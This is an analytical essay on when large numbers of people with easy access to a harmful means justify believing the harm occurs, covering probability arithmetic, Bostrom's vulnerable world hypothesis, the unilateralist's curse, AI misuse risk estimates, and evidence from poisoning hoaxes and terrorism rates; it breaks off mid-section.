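# When Large Numbers and Easy Means Justify Believing That a Harmful Act Occurs

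## The argument and its arithmetic

The scale argument is that when many people have easy means of doing a harmful thing, someone must be doing it. People make this argument about exam cheating, tax evasion and the sale of stolen data, usually in a single sentence. It also appears in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), where one product can reach a large part of humanity and the feared acts range from petty fraud to engineered pandemics.

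Spelled out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A large number of agents, N, have access to a tool that makes a certain harmful act possible.
2. Each agent has some small probability, p, of doing the act in a stated period, such as a year.
3. The agents choose independently of one another.
4. N is so large that N times p, the expected count of acts, is well above 1.
5. Therefore at least one agent almost certainly does the act in that period.

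In conversation, people tend to state premise 1 and jump to the conclusion. On its own, that jump is a fallacy, because it infers that something does happen from the fact that it can. The argument also needs the arithmetic linking N to p, so it is only as good as the grounds for assigning a value to p.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a prominent version of the argument in the January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei fears that AI will give the skills of a trained virologist to people who want to kill but lack the ability. There may be many such people, Amodei writes, and if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), writing that when many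 actors have access to a dangerous technology, "it only takes one individual to cause significant devastation". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has nearly the same sentence.

Amodei's conclusion is weaker than "someone is doing this now". Amodei would bet against an attack happening the moment one becomes widely possible, but sees "a serious risk" when the chances are added up across millions of people and a few years. The probability of an attack at some point in those years can be very different from the probability that someone is carrying one out now.

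### From many agents to near certainty

Start with one agent. If the chance that this agent does the act within the year is p, the chance that the agent refrains is 1 − p. If agents choose independently, the chance that two of them both refrain is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance that all N refrain is (1 − p)^N. Either everyone refrains or at least one agent acts, so:

P(at least one act) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

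When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p. That makes (1 − p)^N very nearly e^(−Np), and the formula becomes:

P(at least one act) ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The probability of at least one act then depends only on Np, the expected number of acts. It is the same for a million people at one in a million as for a billion people at one in a billion. An expected count of 1 gives a probability of 63%, well short of certainty, because an average of one act a year is compatible with many years of none and some years of two or three. An expected count of 3 gives 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, which makes 3 a convenient threshold for "almost certainly".

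Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the formula to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can destroy it. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of entities that have the means to destroy the civilization and P is each entity's yearly chance of using them. Sotos explicitly assumes that the entities act independently and share the same P. To estimate E, Sotos counted researchers with five or more publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and found at most about 180,000. With that E, half of such civilizations would be gone after about 39 years if P is one in 10 million, and after about 390 years if P is one in 100 million. A publication database can provide an estimate of E, but no evidence about which P is right.

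Suppose one billion people use an AI system. The same sensitivity appears when we ask whether at least one of them will use it for a specific terrible act this year.

| Rate p, per user per year | Expected count | Chance of at least one act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A factor of 100 in p separates "probably not" from "certain for practical purposes", and people have little basis for intuition in this range. Someone who has known 5,000 people well would almost surely have met nobody who did the act, whichever row is true, and "vanishingly rare" describes all three rows. Sotos cites an earlier model in which each of 10 billion people has a one-in-10-million chance per year of releasing a deadly biological agent. This implies 1,000 releases a year, although the assumption may sound cautious.

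Specialists also have trouble estimating how often people would attempt such an act. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, drew on a survey of biosecurity experts and practiced forecasters. Their estimates of how often people with a science degree would try to cause an epidemic range from 0.01 to 100 per million people a year, though Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question.

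The length of the period matters as much as the size of the population. If each of a billion users has a 1 in 10 billion chance of committing the act in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 9.5% within one year, 63% within ten years and 95% within thirty, provided N and p stay constant. It can therefore be right to believe that the act will happen eventually, even though it is probably not happening now.

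N can also count occasions instead of people. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI as saying, about testing AI models before release, that "even one in 100,000 performance" would not be good enough. If that means a safeguard that fails once in 100,000 dangerous requests, then after 300,000 such requests the expected number of failures is 3, and the chance of at least one is 95%. More has to happen between a failed safeguard and a harmful act, and estimating how likely that is requires breaking p into its parts.

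### What goes into the rate

Someone who carries out a harmful act has to want to do it, be able to, try, and succeed. So p is a product:

p = P(wants to) × P(able, if wanting to) × P(tries, if willing and able) × P(succeeds, if trying)

The conditions matter because the ability term covers only people who want to do the harm, and they may differ from everybody else. Amodei suggests that ability and motive are negatively correlated. The person with a doctorate in molecular biology has a career and a lot to lose, while the disturbed loner lacks the discipline. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from an AI news outlet, makes a similar observation and adds that the warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence. If this pattern is real, multiplying the population's average ability by its average malice would have overstated p until now. Amodei worries that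 AI breaks the pattern by raising ability among the people who have the motive.

If a tool is accessible, more people are able to use it to cause harm. Access may also improve their odds of success and tempt some people to try because the effort looks smaller, but it is not evidence that anyone wants to cause the harm. One tool also doesn't supply all the ability needed. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor has to combine AI with other capabilities. For example, a toxin designed on a computer harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients, makes it and spreads it.

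Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million wants to do the act, one in 1,000 of those is able, one in ten of the able tries, and one try in ten succeeds. Then p is 1 in 100 billion, and a billion users give a 1% chance of at least one act. If access makes everyone able, p rises to 1 in 100 million and the chance to 99.995%, so the scale argument looks excellent. But if everyone is able and only one person in a billion wants to do the act, p is again 1 in 100 billion and the chance is again 1%. Access can raise the ability factor only to 1, and after that p depends on motive, effort and luck.

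Righetti's report does this calculation with estimates from case studies, comparisons with other violence, and expert judgment. The act is an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes on purpose. Righetti multiplies the number of people with enough schooling and money by the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who would also get past the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release grows into an epidemic. Of the starting population of about 220 million, about 89,000 could carry out such an act without further AI help. A hypothetical AI system that coaches people in both laboratory work and planning raises that number to about 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to nearly 13%.

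Even with 220 million people and a far more capable tool, the most likely number of such epidemics in any given year is zero, because attempts are rare. Righetti estimates 0.3 attempts per million people a year among those with doctorates in laboratory biology, and 0.01 to 0.03 per million among the much larger groups with less training. These rates are guesses by analogy, and Righetti expects them to be harder to narrow down than the model's other parameters. If the true rates were a hundred times higher, the same model would support a very different conclusion.

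In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks and colleagues call the chance of an engineered pandemic "proportional to the number of people with the skills and access", but this holds only if newcomers are as likely to act as the people who already had the skills. In Righetti's estimates, newcomers are less likely to act, so an elevenfold rise in capable people produces a sevenfold rise in risk. The gap would be wider if Righetti had not also doubled the rate of trying among the less trained in the AI scenario. That choice is partly justified because, as Righetti remarks, a person is less likely to spend a year on a plan with a 1% chance of working than three months on one with a 20% chance. Righetti also estimates that, of those willing to put in a month, 32% would last three months and 8% a full year. On those figures, if a tool cut the work from a year to three months, about four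 times as many people would persist to the end.

The breakdown is different for cybercrime because one attacker can strike many times. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per attack. When nine security experts estimated how much AI would change these factors in one scenario, they disagreed far less about the success probabilities than about the other factors. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly multiplies the volume of opportunities by success rates and harm. Neither scheme needs a separate term for motive, because where attacks are already common, a count of past attacks reflects it. There is no such count for an act that nobody has yet carried out, so motive has to be estimated another way.

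### Existence, prevalence and the individual case

The formula supports the claim that at least one agent has done the act, which is an existence claim. A prevalence claim is about how many agents do it, or what share of them, and an individual claim is about whether a particular agent has done it. Someone who argues for an existence claim can easily end up believing one of the other two without having argued for it.

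If each of a university's 30,000 students has a one in 1,000 chance of handing in a dissertation written by a chatbot, the expected number who do so is 30, and the chance that nobody does is about one in ten trillion. A dean would be right to say that somebody is doing it, but wrong to call the practice widespread, since about 999 students in 1,000 wrote their own. Knowing that it happens at the university justifies only a 0.1% suspicion of any one student, so any stronger suspicion about the author of an oddly fluent dissertation has to be based on the dissertation itself. Doubling the number of students would make it even more certain that somebody cheats, but would not change the share who cheat or the suspicion due to any one student.

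Hendrycks and colleagues make part of this move. After arguing that one individual is enough, they say that "several sizable groups" may want to unleash AI systems to cause harm, and they cite an estimate that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. That estimate measures how common a personality type is. The share of people who would attempt mass destruction could be many thousands of times smaller, and the argument that one individual is enough provides no way to estimate it.

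Describing the act loosely causes a similar problem. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and their examples include automated fraud, fake pornography, the persecution of minorities and the search for new toxins. On that definition, "someone misuses AI" is true without any argument from scale, because they could already list cases in 2023. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had forecast that attempts at malicious use would grow along with general use, and compared this to criminals using electricity. That forecast was safe, as it would have been for almost any general technology. Readers go wrong when they become as certain about pathogens as about phishing emails. If one user in 1,000 misuses AI in the broad sense, a billion users include a million misusers, but the rate for any particular grave act is still unknown.

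### Three assumptions and three views

The usual short form of the argument relies on unstated assumptions about motive, independence and detection. The assumption about motive is that some people in any large population want to do the act, so that p never falls below some positive minimum and a large enough N will always make up for a small p.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, a forum essay, calls each actor that acquires superintelligent AI "another roll of the dice", which implies that the actors' choices are independent. But people copy one another, and where imitation or shared causes link their choices, N agents do not amount to N separate chances. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s.

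Detection matters because the person making the argument often cannot point to a case, so must assume that acts can occur without becoming known. This assumption is sometimes plausible. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists believed that more than ten people a year there intend to use it. The assumption is much less plausible for an act that causes something as conspicuous as an epidemic.

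People who agree on the formula still disagree about these assumptions. Some think someone will always commit the act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, posits a residual fraction of people willing to do even very destructive things, so that what matters is who can get the means. Others think willing people are much scarcer than tools, and that for the gravest acts p may be so low that even a billion chances leave the expected count below 1. Still others think nobody can know p by reasoning alone, and that we have to measure whether and how often an act occurs.

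## The case that someone will always do it

The best-known argument that someone will always commit the act starts with an imagined nuclear bomb that anybody could build. It comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that a bomb would take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough.

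In this "easy nukes" story, secrecy fails first. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and some would find the method anyway. If the government bans physics, the expelled students will wonder what the secret is, some will work it out, and someone who opposes the ban will publish it. Confiscating the materials doesn't work either, because glass and metal are everywhere. Then nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge and people who are merely curious begin to destroy cities.

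Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even at great personal sacrifice. They are part of his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing forbidden things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough to include the residual. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

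The danger requires both an easy tool and people willing to use it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, focuses mostly on the tool and proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to find such a tool. Nielsen also describes how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it. On a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, nobody would have seen a fire until someone understood enough chemistry to light one, and that fire could burn across the planet. The scale argument assumes an accessible tool, so it relies on Bostrom only for the claim that some people would be willing to use it.

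### What the law of large numbers contributes

Bostrom thinks if nuclear weapons were easy to make, hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city. He writes that this "almost follows from the law of large numbers" if we also assume that any randomly selected person has a small but appreciable chance of being motivated to do it.

Under the law of large numbers, the observed frequency of an outcome approaches its probability, p, over many independent trials. The law does not require p to be above zero. If nobody would ever do the act, the frequency is zero in a population of any size. If p is one in a trillion, the most likely number of acts among 8 billion people is still zero, and the law holds because that frequency differs from p by only one trillionth. Bostrom concludes that cities would be destroyed only because he assumes that the chance is "appreciable". To get 500 attackers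 from 8 billion people, p has to be about one in 16 million.

Bostrom argues that human character and circumstances are so diverse that, for any action, however "imprudent, immoral, or self-defeating", some residual fraction of humans would choose it. This can't be literally true. We can describe indefinitely many acts, and there are only 8 billion people to do them, so most would never be done. For example, millions of people could walk backwards from Lisbon to Vladivostok while reciting the Portuguese tax code, but almost surely none of them would.

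The premise may also be circular. If "fraction" means a share of the people now alive, the smallest fraction above zero is one person in 8 billion, so a fraction above zero already means that somebody would do it, and the law of large numbers adds nothing. If "fraction" means a probability, it can be above zero and still be too small to make the act likely, so we still need to know how large it is.

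So a lot depends on why this act should attract people when the walk to Vladivostok doesn't. One of Bostrom's reasons is that very different motives lead to it: ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and curiosity. The total p is roughly the sum of the chances from each motive, so showing that extortionists would hold back because they want to survive and spend the money removes only one term. The range of motives is good support for p being above zero, but the sum of six tiny chances is still tiny. If each motive led one person in 10 billion to act, all six together would produce about five attackers worldwide, which is far too few to destroy hundreds of cities, though enough if the harm takes only one attacker.

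Bostrom finds many of the same motives among malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom. But he concedes that the group willing to use nuclear weapons is "surely much smaller", and the comparison doesn't show how much smaller. A forum essay, *The desire to end the world*, has a similar problem with its example of ChaosGPT, an early AI agent that somebody created with the explicit goal of destroying the world but that had no means of doing so. The episode is decent evidence that someone will pursue an outrageous goal when trying requires no sacrifice, but weak evidence about people who would have to seriously intend the harm.

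Bostrom's other reason is salience. Once somebody has destroyed a city this way, everyone knows it can be done, and a person who wants revenge may think of it. Salience helps explain how one attack could turn into hundreds, though not why the first one happens. The simple version of the law also requires attackers' choices to be independent, and they are not if later attackers act partly because of earlier ones.

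Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. That would be more than 8,000 people today. If a few hundred attackers are enough to devastate civilization, the estimate could be ten times too high and the conclusion would still hold. If it is a hundred times too high, the residual is about 80 people and most cities are safe. Bostrom does not support the figure with a count. It is not wildly different from Righetti's numbers for attempts to cause an epidemic, which are also guesses, since 0.03 attempts per million people a year comes to about one per million over thirty years.

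### Ease, number of acts and harm per act

Three variants of Bostrom's thought experiment differ in how hard a single act is and how much harm it does. He does not infer catastrophe just because an act is feasible.

| Scenario | What one act takes | What one act does | Bostrom's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | One unskilled person, one afternoon | Sets off a portable thermonuclear weapon | Definitely a threat to civilization |
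| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Sets off one bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not such a threat, since most cities might escape |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Kills billions with a single release | Civilization probably destroyed within a few years |

The same kind of team could make either the moderately easy bomb or the moderately easy pathogen in a year. If five teams succeed, their bombs damage five cities, but a single pathogen would be enough to devastate civilization. An act that does limited harm therefore has to be easy enough for hundreds of people to do it before the total harm matches that of a single act that does unlimited harm. The number of people with access also matters. Bostrom remarks that a handful of states able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be so alarming if only one in a million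 of those with that ability would do it.

Because of the same trade-off, Bostrom doubts that shrinking the residual would help much. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology will be, or how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with it. Suppose that 1,000 people are willing, and that the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Halving the number of willing people to 500 would prevent devastation only if the number needed is between 500 and 1,000, which has a probability of about 10%. Bostrom's own figure is a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

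This makes the argument robust to small errors. But if only ten people are willing instead of 1,000, the same calculation removes two-thirds of the risk. This comparison is more relevant because estimates of p could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The five-person teams raise a separate problem, because the argument from human diversity is about individuals. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it "almost certain that at least a handful" of the world's 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. But they point out that doing so would be much harder for an individual than for a group, and that a group's members usually have to share the wish. In practice this means sharing an ideology, and few ideologies have ending the world as a goal. Eight thousand willing individuals scattered around the world therefore can't be counted as 1,600 teams.

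For the pathogen scenario, Bostrom relies instead on two real groups: al-Qaeda, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. It is less clear whether they would have used a weapon that kills billions. According to *Who shapes global risk*, a review essay, the scholar Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members of Aum and concluded that they did not want to annihilate humanity. They expected other people to start a nuclear war, and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe Aum's leader as believing that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse itself. But in their account he also expected to emerge as a new Christ, which is a reason to avoid a weapon that leaves nobody to rule.

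Difficulty also changes who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who should we fear more*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps that actors with more resources are more likely to complete. Weak actors are far more numerous, but power is so unequally distributed that in their model the culprit is more likely to be a powerful actor. If that is right, it is a mistake to count everyone with access to one tool equally in N while the other steps remain hard. Sandberg and Nelson accept that the balance could change if technology makes those steps much easier, as it already has in Bostrom's easy-nukes world.

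### Agents who mean well

Someone who means no harm may still do a damaging thing because they mistakenly think it is a good idea. The more people who can do it, the more likely it is that at least one of them will make that mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose several laboratories have made the same discovery, and each could publish it. All of them care only about the common good. Publication would do harm, which we score as a value of −1, but no laboratory knows this value. Each makes its own estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single laboratory then has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one does so is about 50%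 with four laboratories, 82% with ten, and 97% with twenty.

This is the formula from the previous section with p = 0.16. The most optimistic laboratory determines whether the act occurs. As more laboratories join in, the highest estimate tends to get further from the truth, even though the average estimate gets closer to it.

Bostrom and colleagues give some historical cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia to hunt, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many others could have imported rabbits but had not. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. In the easy-nukes story, the person who defies the ban on physics could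 reason the same way. Well-meaning people can thus help to spread a dangerous tool, and then it takes only a few people with worse intentions to use it.

In the example, if the act's true value is −6, a given agent has about a one-in-a-billion chance of mistaking it for a good idea, so with a billion agents there is a 63% chance that the curse alone leads somebody to do it. But this result depends on the far tail of a bell curve, and there is no good reason to think that people's errors about mass death follow a bell curve that far out. It also assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which they won't be if everyone has read the same warnings. The curse means that a catastrophe doesn't require malice, but we still have to find out p, the chance that a given agent acts.

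Agents can also lower p once they realize how many others could act. If I am the only one of twenty to favor publishing, that is some evidence that I have misjudged it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution is best when the act is as likely to be good as bad. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate of the act's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. If people behave this way, p falls as N grows, so we can't multiply a fixed p by a growing number of agents.

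Institutions can have the same effect. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. Many laboratories had the means to break the moratorium, but it held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, considers cooling the planet by putting sulphates into the stratosphere, which would be cheap enough for most cities. Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that any city will try, even though the curse implies that one almost certainly will, because countries settle such matters through long and tedious negotiations. Armstrong expects the curse to be worst where there are no such protections: small chances of extreme disaster, poorly regulated areas, and new technologies. Armstrong thinks future AI belongs to all three categories.

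Bostrom and colleagues admit that unilateral action has often turned out well. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, emphasizes this admission. Good outcomes are a reason to hesitate before telling everyone to conform, but they don't weaken the prediction that somebody will act, because Ellsberg did act.

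### Who belongs to the residual

Critics have complained that writers on catastrophe discuss dangerous tools at length but say hardly anything about the people who would use them. Torres (2016) made this complaint about the whole literature in *Agential Risks*, three years before Bostrom's paper. Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has a doomsday button. Anyone who presses it to cause human extinction must want everyone to die, themselves included. This rules out states and political terrorists, including al-Qaeda, because they want to change the world rather than end it. Torres concludes that there are fewer types of willing agent than one might suspect.

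In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković directs the complaint at Bostrom, writing that "little attention is devoted" to the residual's properties. Ćirković warns against treating the residual as a fixed list of people. Like the richest 1%, it gains and loses members all the time, so we should ask what makes somebody join, and Ćirković's answer is totalitarianism. The "Ye Wenjie effect" is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat a parent to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

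If Ćirković is right, p depends on politics, and mass surveillance, one of the remedies Bostrom discusses, could make more people want to destroy the world. The novel and the general studies of totalitarianism that Ćirković cites make this mechanism believable, but they don't show how many people it affects. Ćirković offers the point as an addition to Bostrom's framework, and it doesn't affect the claim that a residual exists.

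One answer a defender of Bostrom can give is that we can know someone will do a thing without knowing what kind of person will do it. I can be sure that somebody will commit a murder in France next year without knowing anything about the murderer. This is correct, but I am sure of it because the police have counted murders for a long time, and nobody has a comparable count of people destroying cities.

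The defender can also say that we know something about who these people are. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could motivate a group to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization: that the world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it, that humanity must disappear for nature's sake, and that ending all life would end suffering. They connect Aum Shinrikyo with the first and the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls humans an alien species, with the second. They found no group that had explicitly adopted the third. *Who shapes global risk* mentions a related case from 2025, in which an attacker motivated by an ideology opposed to having children used a conventional bomb against a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Torres, despite the doubts about types, thinks that the teenagers who carried out the Columbine school shooting would plausibly have pressed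 the button, and that loners with private grievances may be the most numerous kind of willing agent.

The best answer, I think a defender would say, is that Torres's button sets the bar too high.

This case requires someone who wants everybody dead. In the easy-nukes world, by contrast, an attacker who destroys one city need not want to die or want humanity to die. The attacker could be a nationalist or a failed extortionist. Hundreds of such people could ruin civilization without coordinating or sharing any aim.

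This answer works for the bombs but much less well for the pathogen. Few of the people who would destroy an enemy's city would also kill billions, including their own families and allies. In Bostrom's comparison, the five-person team stays equally willing while the harm of one act rises from part of a city to most of the world. If willingness falls faster than the number of acts needed, the moderately easy pathogen could be less likely to devastate civilization than the very easy bombs, even though one use of the pathogen would be enough.

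## The case that willing people are scarcer than tools

Whether fewer people are willing to commit more harmful acts is partly an empirical question, because people have long had easy ways to do great harm. Anyone with a car can drive into a crowd, and anyone can poison food they give away. Those who think willing people are scarce point to how rarely this happens.

The criminologist Gary LaFree noted in *Six reasons why stopping terrorism is so challenging* that in many of the years before 2017, the United States had fewer than 25 terrorist attacks, compared with about 13,000 homicides a year. Terrorists can use the same guns, knives and cars as other killers, and the same 325 million or so people had access to them, so access can't explain a gap of more than 500 to one. Police put extra effort into stopping terrorists, which explains some of the gap, but most of it is probably because far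 fewer people want to commit terrorism than want to kill for other reasons.

### Poisoned candy and poisoned capsules

In a 2011 poll, 24% of American parents with young children worried that a stranger would poison their children's Halloween treats. The sociologist Joel Best began to doubt the danger as a graduate student because he couldn't see why anyone would do it. His friends were outraged and insisted that of course some people did, which was the scale argument without any calculation to support it.

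A child's death from a poisoned treat would be a big news story, so Best searched Halloween reports from 1958 to 1983 in the *Chicago Tribune*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Best, who published the study with Horiuchi in 1985, found no report of a child killed or seriously injured by a contaminated treat collected while trick-or-treating. Best has updated the search every year since, and after more than fifty years of data the result is the same.

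One boy did die of poisoned candy, in Texas in 1974, but his own father poisoned him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), the father wanted to collect on a life insurance policy and blamed the death on Halloween candy. Best presumes that the man thought Halloween maniacs poisoned children all the time and expected one more poisoning to arouse no suspicion. The police arrested him, and Texas later executed him. The press also linked four other deaths to Halloween candy, but all four had other causes. One little boy had got into an uncle's heroin. A girl in Los Angeles had died of a congenital heart problem, as Best explained in WNYC's *Why the urban legend of contaminated Halloween candy won't disappear*.

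Suppose 30 million American homes hand out treats each year. If one home in a million tried to poison a child each Halloween, there would be 30 attempts a year and 1,500 in fifty years. Even if only one attempt in ten did serious harm, there would be 150 victims, and Best would surely have come across some of them. So p for this act is probably far below one in a million, although the act is cheap and needs no skill.

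Best writes that nobody can prove a negative, so the act may have happened somewhere, but "it isn't common". Milder versions may well be real. According to the Museum of Hoaxes website, the 1985 study also listed 18 minor injuries and a larger number of reports of contaminated treats that hurt nobody. Best suspected that most of those reports were hoaxes.

A similar act did occur in 1982, a month before Halloween. Seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that somebody had laced with cyanide. As far as anyone knows, the poisoner had no connection to the victims, and nobody has stood trial for the killings. Other people then copied the crime. In the next month the US Food and Drug Administration received about 270 reports of suspected tampering, though it judged only a few dozen to be genuine. In 1986 Stella Nickell, of Washington State, killed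 her husband with poisoned Excedrin capsules for the insurance money. She also left poisoned bottles in shops to make his death look like the work of a random poisoner, and one of those bottles killed a stranger.

The Tylenol poisonings of September 1982 show that a harmful act can occur even when few people are willing to commit it, since the killer needed no help. In August, someone could have argued that nobody would poison strangers through products sold in shops, because it had always been easy and never seemed to happen, but they would have been wrong within weeks.

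The risk of getting caught may explain why this happened with capsules but, as far as Best can tell, not with candy. A child who falls ill at Halloween has visited a few dozen homes on known streets, whereas somebody who leaves a bottle in a shop is gone before anyone buys it. If that is the reason, a small difference in the attacker's risk can change p a great deal, and a rate measured for one way of poisoning strangers may not hold for another. A poisoner also doesn't have to be a sadist. The Texas father and Nickell both wanted money and used the idea of a random poisoner as cover.

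### Why simple terrorist attacks are rare

In June 2017, three men with a van and knives killed people on and around London Bridge. In response, the terrorism specialist Brian Michael Jenkins wrote RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), asking why such attacks don't happen almost daily.

Jenkins starts with a calculation that resembles the scale argument. In opinion surveys, 5% of the 3.3 million Muslims in the United States expressed favorable views of violent jihadist groups, which Jenkins converts into roughly 60,000 adult men. Jihadist attacks in the country since September 11, 2001 had killed an average of about five people each. At that rate, 60,000 attackers would kill 300,000 people, and even 1% of them would kill more people than died on September 11. But in nearly 16 years, 25 homegrown jihadists had carried out attacks and killed fewer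 than 100 people.

That is one in 2,400 of the supposed pool, or 0.04%. (Jenkins gives a percentage about a hundred times smaller, apparently by mistake.) The annual rate is about one in 38,000. The 60,000 people in the pool had already expressed sympathy to a pollster, so even asking people directly about their attitudes is a very poor way to estimate how many will act.

Jenkins's main explanation is that supporting violence is very different from being willing to commit it. The internet lets sympathizers take part vicariously, by boasting and making threats online without going further. Persuading a stranger from a distance to commit murder is also hard, especially when the attacker will probably die. Relatives and friends talk some people out of it. Would-be attackers have to worry that anyone they recruit is an informant, so they tend to work alone or in tiny groups.

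Seven years earlier, after a car bomb failed to go off in Times Square, the security technologist Bruce Schneier gave three reasons why terrorist attacks are rare in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* First, attacks are harder than they look in films, because gathering the people, the plan and the materials without making a mistake is much harder than the attack itself. Second, there are few terrorists. Third, small attacks do little for an organization like al-Qaeda, which needs to frighten its enemies and impress its supporters, and which set a high standard with the September 11 attacks. Schneier concedes that terrorism is easy for a loner who just wants to die dramatically. If such attacks are rare too, it must be mostly because few people want to carry them out.

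The argument from al-Qaeda's aims has become weaker. Jenkins wrote that by 2017 both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State (ISIS) were urging followers to carry out whatever attacks they could easily manage. According to figures Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West had more than tripled during the decade. The means had hardly changed. An organization can decide within a few years that small attacks are useful after all, so a low p that depends on its strategy may not stay low.

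In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the essayist Gwern doubts that strategy explains much about terrorism. Three-quarters of the terrorist incidents in Europe that Gwern discusses cost less than $10,000, and a knife attack costs almost nothing. Yet groups seldom make the attacks that would hurt their enemies most, and they seldom get what they say they want. Of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% achieved their strategic demands, and in a sample of 28 well-known campaigns, none achieved its policy goals by attacking civilians. Gwern concludes that people join mainly for comradeship and status. A group can give its members comradeship without making many attacks, so its size is a poor guide to how many it makes.

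Gwern's explanation undercuts Schneier's. If terrorists care little about political results, the uselessness of small attacks won't restrain them. The disagreement affects whether terrorists would adopt new weapons. A strategic leader would adopt a cheap weapon that kills many people if it served the cause, while recruits who want comradeship have little reason to care how destructive the weapons are. The same organization probably contains both, and the evidence Gwern cites about why recruits join does not show what their leaders would choose.

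The political scientist John Mueller emphasizes incompetence. In a 2015 talk, he compared many American terrorists, real and would-be, to the Three Stooges, and said that they would probably have done damage only "on an extremely small scale" even if the FBI had left them alone. *Awkward timing* (Lott, 2015) reported the talk, which took place a few days after coordinated gunmen and bombers had killed 130 people in Paris. The Paris attack shows that competent groups exist, but expectations of terrorism have been much too high before. *The Terrorism Delusion*, by Mueller and Stewart, quotes Rudy Giuliani, the mayor of New York in 2001, as recalling that on the day the towers fell, any security expert would have predicted dozens of attacks. Al-Qaeda had just shown that such attacks were possible, and the experts inferred that many more were coming.

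### Why willing people are often unable

Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model of biological misuse helps explain why ability and motive might be negatively related, as Amodei suggests. The model's actors range from lone amateurs to governments, and each has a level of power, meaning its money, skill, equipment and staff.

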